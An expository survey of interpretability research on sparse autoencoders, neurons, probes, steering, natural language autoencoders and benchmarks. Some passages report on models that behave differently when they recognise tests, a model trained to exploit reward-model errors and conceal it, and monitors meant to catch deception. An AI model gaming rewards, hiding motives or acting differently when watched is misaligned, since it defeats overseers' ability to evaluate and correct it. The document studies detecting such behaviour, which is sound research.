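These figures probably make some SAEs look worse than they are. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the strongest latents on each token, even for SAEs trained with a different rule. They also mixed each prediction with a uniform guess, so their losses aren't comparable with ordinary ones. Part of the difference between layers comes from the model, whose later layers amplified errors that the SAE introduced early on. The loss rose less in the other two models, from 7.19 to 7.39 bits in GPT-2 Small and from 5.94 to 6.41 bits in Gemma-2B.

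Many papers convert such results into "loss recovered", the share of the possible damage that an SAE avoids. This can make a poor result look good. If random guessing counts as the worst case, the layer-30 SAE recovers 92% of the loss, yet the patched model's top prediction matched the original's on only 67% of tokens. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq suggested measuring how much compute it would take to train a model that performed as well as the patched one. He roughly guessed that for most SAEs of the time, this was between 1% and 10% of the compute used to train the original model, or less. His estimate may not hold for current SAEs.

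Explained variance can also mislead because it measures error relative to the variance of the activations. If a small model's activations have a variance of 100 and the SAE leaves a squared error of 10, it explains 90% of the variance. If a larger model's activations have a variance of 1,000 and the SAE leaves an error of 50, it explains 95%, although the error is five times as large. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes something similar in the middle layers of the residual stream, where explained variance improved as the models grew but the patched models' predictions got worse.

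An SAE can pass the reinsertion test even if its latents are not the units the network computes with. The useless dictionary with a latent for every activation would pass perfectly, and so would an exact copy of the original activations. The test can still show that a dictionary has left out something the network uses.

### The 2026 case for ordinary neurons

Neurons in MLP blocks automatically meet much of Heimersheim's criterion, because they are part of the model and can be found without a dataset. The network also applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons computationally different from arbitrary directions. Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to understand, but several groups challenged that belief in 2026.

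In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues used MLP neurons to trace circuits, the chains of components behind particular behaviours. They reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. This weakened one of the main practical arguments for SAEs, that neurons would give much longer and messier explanations.

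In October, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. He and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored the car feature as a combination of neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata now thinks that nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example. He also gives a simpler explanation for the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, which is that both contain a similar V shape.

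Cammarata blames the many unreadable neurons in the last layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its design. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. If he is right, a small model's true feature is "dog" rather than the separate breeds, and the small model isn't a compressed version of a larger one.

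For language models, he attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He cautions that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

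In their November study, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested parts of this picture on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what made each neuron fire and how later components used its output, grouped these patterns into "modes", and found that most neurons have one dominant role.

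AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since a rough description like "boats" would separate most passages about ships from random ones. In a harder test, the judge used descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and its simulations restored 73% of the recoverable performance after the neuron was switched off. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that only summarises known examples.

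In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by their effect on the model's output instead of by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so it has a single function in terms of output. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Shone did this work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

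Shone and Dunlap then tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These results show that neurons can be useful without extra training, but don't prove that they are the right units.

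### Objections to the case for neurons

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that people can understand neural networks. Arora et al. and Shone and Dunlap reached related conclusions outside Goodfire, so this interest is less of a concern for the general claim than for Goodfire's particular numbers. Cammarata describes his essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

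According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier...* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton's point could hold even if every neuron had one clear job, because explaining a model also requires explaining how its neurons work together.

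inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated part of Goodfire's test on 23 models. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the total still went up:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
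| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one prediction, even if each neuron is clear. Explaining a particular behaviour may require far fewer, since it doesn't require preserving all of the model's predictions. The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure left out a shared expert that is active on every token. Including it raised the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that sorts tokens between experts. The group had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model. They invited Goodfire to respond,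 but the post drew no comments in its first days.

The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks how well neuron descriptions would hold up on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and on patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Models are most likely to behave unexpectedly on such inputs, and good average results on ordinary text could hide failures on them.

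Some earlier work also points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the image model AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is an old model, and Cammarata's argument is partly that newer designs have cleaner neurons. But when Anthropic tried SoLU, an activation function that strengthens a layer's most active neurons relative to the others, it made some features easier to interpret and may have made others even harder, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. A survey of readable neurons could miss whatever the network represents in weak activations spread across many neurons.

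### If researchers overestimated superposition

A network with clean neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

The weights support at least the first part of that argument. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 such neurons but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors would have to overlap even if each neuron had a single clear function. The residual stream is therefore a sum of many overlapping directions, much as the hidden-directions view assumes, but anyone can read the neurons' directions from the weights without training an SAE.

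Even so, knowing the neurons' directions doesn't tell us which directions in the residual stream are the true features. Several neurons may each add something that makes "John" more likely, while a later layer responds only to their total. In that case the neurons are the units that write to the residual stream, but the later layer reads a direction they share. An SAE latent for "John" could match that direction better than any single neuron.

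## The view that no set of features is the right one and usefulness decides

In the example of the "John" neurons, the best list of units depends on whether we want to explain what writes to the residual stream or what a later layer reads from it. Some researchers go further and hold that no list is the right one. They see a dictionary as a description of the model, which we should judge by how well it serves a purpose. Different purposes may call for different dictionaries, just as hikers and lorry drivers use maps of the same valley at different scales.

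On this view, a latent's label can still be wrong, as when a latent labelled "Arabic script" mostly fires on Hebrew, but such facts don't determine a single correct list of features. Bricken and colleagues found one broad base64 latent in one dictionary and three narrower ones in another. Someone who wants to filter encoded data out of a training set needs only the broad one, while someone studying how the model predicts the next character may need the three narrower ones. The two dictionaries can't both be right on the hidden-directions view, but they can both be good descriptions on this one.

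The bold version of this view is that there are no true features, because a model consists of weights and activations and people impose every way of dividing them up. The cautious version is that true features may exist, but research doesn't have to wait for someone to find them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), for example, advise people who aren't searching for a model's basic units to choose whatever size of SAE suits their task. The bold version would require evidence that several descriptions fit a model equally well and that nothing about the model favours any of them. The cautious version requires only evidence that looking for true features has been a poor guide to useful work, and most of the results that changed people's minds were of this kind.

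### SAE latents against ordinary probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. The standard choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability. With thousands of weights and few labelled examples, the probe can easily pick up accidental patterns. An SAE might help, because if a few latents already track the property, a probe that uses only those latents has far fewer weights to learn.

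Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets. They built SAE probes from the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They also tested the probes where they expected latents to help, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes beat other methods on some datasets, but a practitioner wouldn't know in advance which ones. They therefore simulated someone who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on validation examples. Adding SAE probes to those methods did not consistently improve results. The latents also helped reveal mislabelled examples and misleading correlations in the datasets, but simpler methods could too.

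In March 2025, Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of data absent from training. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, although the team had expected interpretable latents to generalise better. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar data, which suggests the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

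### Steering and the reply to AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. To steer with a latent, researchers usually set its strength to a chosen value α, compute the new reconstruction and add back the SAE's original error. Since the reconstruction is a sum, all the other latents cancel out, and the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − f)d

where f is the latent's original strength and d is its direction. So the SAE's only contribution is the direction, and the direction is only useful if someone knows what effect it has.

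In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making Gemma-2 models work a given concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is pulled towards the lowest rating and is 0 if any rating is 0. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. A direction found by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored only 0.165.

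Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that this comparison had underrated SAEs. AxBench used labels that a language model had already written for the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They dropped latents that scored poorly on a measure of influence over the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the best of 20 steering strengths for each latent, whereas AxBench, by their account, had used one strength for all of them.

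With these changes, the latents scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA but still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since the models had been trained to follow instructions. Their result suggests that poor labels and tuning, not just poor directions, lowered SAEs' scores in AxBench.

But the new test was also easier in one respect, because AxBench started from a list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the matches that looked most promising. They showed that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept someone needs. They also used labelled data, though much of the appeal of SAEs had been that they don't need any.

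Jørgensen and Hansen's description of an SAE fits the cautious form of the view. They treat it as a collection of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet, and suggest that successful steering confirms what "we may consider the 'ground truth' labels" of the latents. If so, there can be a right answer about what a given latent does even if there is none about which latents a dictionary should contain.

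### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (December 2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks was no longer the main goal of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Looking back, the team found it hard to say what a lower error meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how small an imperfect SAE's error had to be, or what an improvement would make possible.

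Nanda and colleagues now recommend measuring progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal for future ones. A proxy task is good if success at it should convince a researcher that the larger goal is closer. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal, and another group can try to find it without being told what it is. Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning.

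Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although a main hope for SAEs had been that they would find cleaner directions for concepts. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector could in principle have added misalignment instead of revealing it, though they doubt that it did.

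Nanda and colleagues still regard SAEs as powerful when researchers don't know what to look for. Researchers in one project they supervised were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make a model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked simple questions. But once researchers know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues think they usually do better by collecting labelled examples of it. They mention one partial exception, in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though the SAE did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

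None of this commits them to the bold claim. They suspect that networks contain some clear structure driving their main behaviours, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They also say they can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed. Their argument is about where an additional researcher would do the most good, and it could be right even if every model had a definite list of true features.

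### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't use a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. A verbaliser receives the activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description. A reconstructor receives only this description and produces an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

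The goal of training is to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression. The verbaliser produces words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning. This makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, and in some early runs they became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both parts on the resulting summaries. They also penalised the verbaliser when its wording drifted too far. The explained variance was typically 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

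When the group paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This suggests that the two parts did not rely heavily on a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

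The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". In a different task, the model had learned from its prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The second result makes it less likely that such edits work only by promoting the words they contain.

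The descriptions also contain many false statements, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA's description named a source that did not appear in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only statements about the text, and it is harder to verify statements about what the model believes.

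For one such belief, the group measured how often NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They couldn't observe the belief directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it. The measure was generally higher on tests than in ordinary use, rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. It flagged 4% of transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, which the group took as a rough level of noise. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The group considers the measure useful for comparisons, but not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes anything.

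They also compared NLAs with SAEs on an auditing task. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed latents for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them. Agents with an NLA could find the motive even without access to the model's training data. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the motive, but an auditor of a real model could also start with a copy of that model.

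NLAs give the usefulness view some support. If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation almost as well from a paraphrase as from the original wording, no particular wording is the right one. But the model could still have true features. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers, so the word "rabbit" may help it rebuild the activation because the model has a direction for rabbits.

The group also used SAE latents to check NLA descriptions. In one case, a faulty tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the effects of SAE latents, including one for numbers ending in 91.

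### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where much of the work on SAEs had begun. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what it is doing. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real cases of unwanted behaviour.

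Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. This is a judgement about which research is likely to produce useful results soon, and the team could make it without deciding whether true features exist.

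### What success and failure on tasks can show

When an SAE loses to logistic regression, that is at most weak evidence that a language model has no true features, because a poor SAE can fail at a task even if true features exist. DeepMind's probes did worse on reconstructions partly, it seems, because the SAE had lost information, and some of the latents in AxBench probably had the wrong labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found poor results for SAE probes on synthetic data, where the true features exist by construction.

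Even a perfect dictionary might do worse than logistic regression on such a test, because logistic regression learns from labels for the exact property being tested. "Harmful request" may be a human category that covers hundreds of the model's features rather than a feature itself. A probe that can weight every number in the activation could then outperform one that uses 20 true features. The negative results are stronger evidence against the more practical claim that current SAEs give researchers better access to the concepts they care about.

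A latent can also do well on a test without representing the concept being tested. Suppose a test has equal numbers of scam emails and other emails, and 95% of the scam emails contain a link, compared with 5% of the others. A latent that fires on links would classify 95% of the emails correctly, but it would fail once scammers stopped using links.

Something like this may have happened in earlier work on auditing. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and others found that agents could uncover a model's hidden motive with an SAE trained on the documents that had taught the model about it, but not with an SAE trained on other text. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search engine for those documents.

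A dictionary can be useful on one set of data and useless on another, which is a problem for anyone who judges dictionaries only by their usefulness. Nanda and colleagues warn of this with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on a proxy task without achieving the real goal, and to test on different data.

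### The case for explanations that hold in new situations

Someone who believes in true features can reply that safety work mostly concerns cases nobody has tested. testingthewaters points to a 2021 statement of the field's aims, in which Elhage and others hoped that reverse engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in models "that have not yet been built". A classifier that works on today's examples may depend on correlations that later disappear, but an explanation of what the network computes should keep working as long as the network computes the same thing, even if the text looks different.

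A commenter on the Alignment Forum raised a related objection to *A Pragmatic Vision*, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that when researchers measure both understanding and performance, performance ends up deciding which work continues. It also criticises NLAs on the grounds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts people want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems with NLAs.

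Nanda and colleagues answer that understanding can be tested by making a prediction that could turn out false. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. DeepMind's probing experiment also gives them a strong example, because the ordinary probe performed better on unfamiliar data than the supposedly more interpretable latents.

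Someone who believes in true features can say that those latents weren't the true ones. That may well be correct, but it needs more support than the fact that they failed. The strong form of the usefulness view, that nothing about a model favours one way of dividing it up, would be hard to maintain if one way kept predicting the model's behaviour in new situations where others failed.

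## The view that benchmarks can define what a true feature is

Researchers who disagree about what features are could still agree on a set of tests. They could then use "true feature" to mean any latent that passes, without first deciding whether a feature is a hidden direction, a unit of computation or just a useful description. Much of the work on new SAE designs already proceeds roughly like this. Researchers change the design, train a few SAEs, and keep the change if scores on a standard benchmark go up.

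### Defining a term by its test

Operationalism is the idea that the meaning of a scientific term is the procedure for measuring it. The American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed it in 1927. His laboratory had reached pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, which gave him good reason to ask what "pressure" means where nobody can measure it. He answered that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

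Bridgman's main example was length. We can measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler, but measuring the distance to a star requires a long chain of reasoning about light. He concluded that these are, strictly speaking, two concepts because they involve two procedures. He accepted using one word for both only if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could work.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), most philosophers and psychologists now consider it extreme to define a concept by the procedure used to measure it. One problem is that nobody could then ask whether the procedure measures the concept well. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. If that were all "hunger" meant, two rats that last ate six hours ago would be equally hungry, even if one had spent the whole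 time running.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) took the milder view that a test reflects an attribute, such as anxiety, but does not define it. They called such an attribute a "construct". In their example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also track friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and are almost unrelated to the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Construct validity is the extent to which such evidence supports interpreting the scores as a measure of the construct. No single result settles it, because each one tests only part of a larger network of predictions. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this approach for cases where no available standard is fully adequate. SAE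 researchers face such a case because they have no known set of true features to check their results against.

In their writing, interpretability researchers mostly rely on construct validity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) calls reconstruction and sparsity "proxy metrics" that researchers use because they lack ground truth. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, warns that a metric could give very repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing, which would be impossible if the metric defined what it measured. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a valid explanation, by definition, to refer to real entities within the model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite Bridgman, but only for the point that what we observe depends partly on how we measure it.

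Their practice is often closer to operationalism. When benchmark scores are the only evidence that one SAE is better than another, "better" means little more than "higher-scoring". Chanin describes a field in which researchers justify each new design by small differences in these scores, and later work builds on whichever design scored highest.

### How SAEBench works

SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs, compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One measure, loss recovered, applies to a whole dictionary, so it can't identify which latents are true features. The other seven come closer to testing single latents or small groups of them.

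**Automated interpretability** measures how well a description of a latent predicts which passages activate it. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads passages that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes the description. A judge model then receives the description and 14 new passages. Four of these activate the latent, two of them very strongly, and the other ten are random. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions. If none of the random passages happened to activate the latent, a judge that always answered "none" would score 10 out of 14, or 71%, so a score of 80% is only nine percentage points above that baseline.

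**Sparse probing** starts from concepts set by 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or the language of a speech. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues build a probe from the single latent whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then measure the probe's accuracy on new examples. They repeat the test with two and five latents.

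**Feature absorption** happens when a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for words beginning with S might fire on most such words but not on "short", because the latent for "short" already encodes its first letter. Firing one latent instead of two is sparser, so training for sparsity encourages absorption. To measure it, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each first letter and treat the probe's direction as the correct one. They calculate what fraction of the reconstruction along that direction comes from latents other than the letter's main ones. If the main latents contribute 1 unit and the others contribute 3, the absorption score for that word is 3/4.

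**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** begins with a classifier that has learned a bad shortcut. For example, if all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, a classifier for the two professions will learn to rely on gender. The researchers find the latents that matter most for recognising gender, usually 20 of them, and set them to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They then test the classifier on data with men and women in both professions:

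SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removing the latents raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 15/25, or 0.6.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** tests whether different concepts have different latents. The researchers train a separate classifier for each of several professions. They zero out the latents that matter most for recognising dentists, measure how much accuracy every classifier loses, and repeat this for each profession. The score is the average loss for the intended profession minus the average loss for the others. If the dentist classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3, the difference for dentists is 0.17.

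**RAVEL**, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from an earlier benchmark, tests the language model's own answers. The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy some of Tokyo's latent strengths into the code for Paris, and let the model continue from the new reconstruction. If country and language have separate latents, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. A training procedure uses 7,000 labelled examples to choose which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

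**Unlearning** tests whether an SAE can help remove dangerous knowledge. The researchers choose latents that fire often on hazardous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, then set those latents to large negative values whenever they fire. The result is good if the model fails questions about dangerous biology but keeps more than 99% of its accuracy on subjects such as history and geography.

If each of these tests were a definition, a true feature would be something different each time:

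| Test | A latent is a true feature if ... | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | a language model can describe it well enough to predict when it fires | Usefulness |
| Sparse probing | it can detect a named concept almost by itself | Hidden directions |
| Feature absorption | it fires on every case of its concept, including those with narrower latents of their own | Hidden directions |
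| SCR | removing it, along with a few others, frees a classifier from a bad shortcut | Usefulness |
| TPP | removing it makes one concept harder to detect and leaves the others alone | Hidden directions |
| RAVEL | replacing its strength changes one fact in the model's answers and not related facts | Units of computation |
| Unlearning | forcing it to be negative removes one kind of knowledge and spares the rest | Usefulness |

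Some of these matches are loose. Automated interpretability fits the usefulness view because a direction could exist, and the model could use it, without being easy for anyone to describe. SCR and TPP don't belong with the units-of-computation view, although both involve ablation, because a latent can pass even if the model makes no use of it. The researchers ablate latents in the SAE's reconstruction and then test classifiers that they trained themselves, without running the language model's later layers. The unlearning test does run the model, but it sets latents to negative strengths, which they never have in normal use. Success therefore shows that a latent is good for controlling the model more than it shows what the latent normally does.

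### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares SAEs with other methods as well as with each other. In the first of its two tracks, researchers try to find the connections inside a model that matter most for a task. They replace the activity on all the other connections with activity from a different prompt, and measure how much of the model's original behaviour remains.

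The second track includes SAEs and tests whether a method can find a particular step in the model's reasoning. Researchers first write a simple algorithm that the model might be following. For addition, the algorithm might include a variable for whether to carry a one. This variable is 1 in 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, and 0 in 30 + 47. If we change only this variable to 0 in the first sum, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42.

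The researchers then try the same change in the language model. They run it on 17 + 25, but replace the parts of the activation that supposedly represent the carried one with the values they have when the model runs on 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, this supports the claim that those parts represent the carried one. The score is the percentage of replacements after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

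Mueller and colleagues tried replacing SAE latents, plain entries of the residual stream, or the whole activation. For latents and plain entries, a training procedure used labelled examples to choose which ones to replace. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn new directions for the variable. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers:

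| Variable | DAS | Plain entries | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | 88% | 82% | 70% | 63% |
| Position of the correct choice | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Country of a city | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Language of a city | 62% | 54% | 53% | 45% |
| Carried one | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than "neurons", meaning single entries of any activation. This result is worse for SAEs than the same result against MLP neurons would be, because there is less reason to think that single entries of the residual stream are meaningful units. The gap was small for facts about cities, and in the best layer the latents were one point ahead for continent and language. They used existing public SAEs, and better SAEs might score higher.

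SAEBench finds that latents from Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Mueller and colleagues used for Gemma, score clearly higher on automated interpretability than MLP neurons or entries of the residual stream. The latents' activity is easier to describe, even though they are no better for changing a chosen step in the model's reasoning.

### A French latent that does nothing

The tests can disagree about a single latent. Suppose we run a model on 10,000 passages, 1,000 of them in French, and the latent fires on 900 of the French passages and 100 of the others.

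Precision is the share of the passages activating the latent that are French, which is 900/1,000, or 0.9. Recall is the share of the French passages that activate the latent, which is also 900/1,000, or 0.9. F1 combines the two using their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.9

F1 is more informative than accuracy here because French is rare. A latent that never fired would classify 90% of the passages correctly but detect no French. A latent that always fired would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, giving an F1 of about 0.18.

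Suppose that ablating our latent changes none of the model's predictions. The latent would still do very well on automated interpretability. Given the description "French text" and typical passages, a perfect judge would correctly classify about 90% of the four activating passages and about 99% of the ten others, and score roughly 96%. In sparse probing, a classifier using only this latent could be right on about 98% of the 10,000 passages. The latent might also pass TPP, since removing it could make French harder for an outside classifier to detect, depending on how much other latents also reveal about the language.

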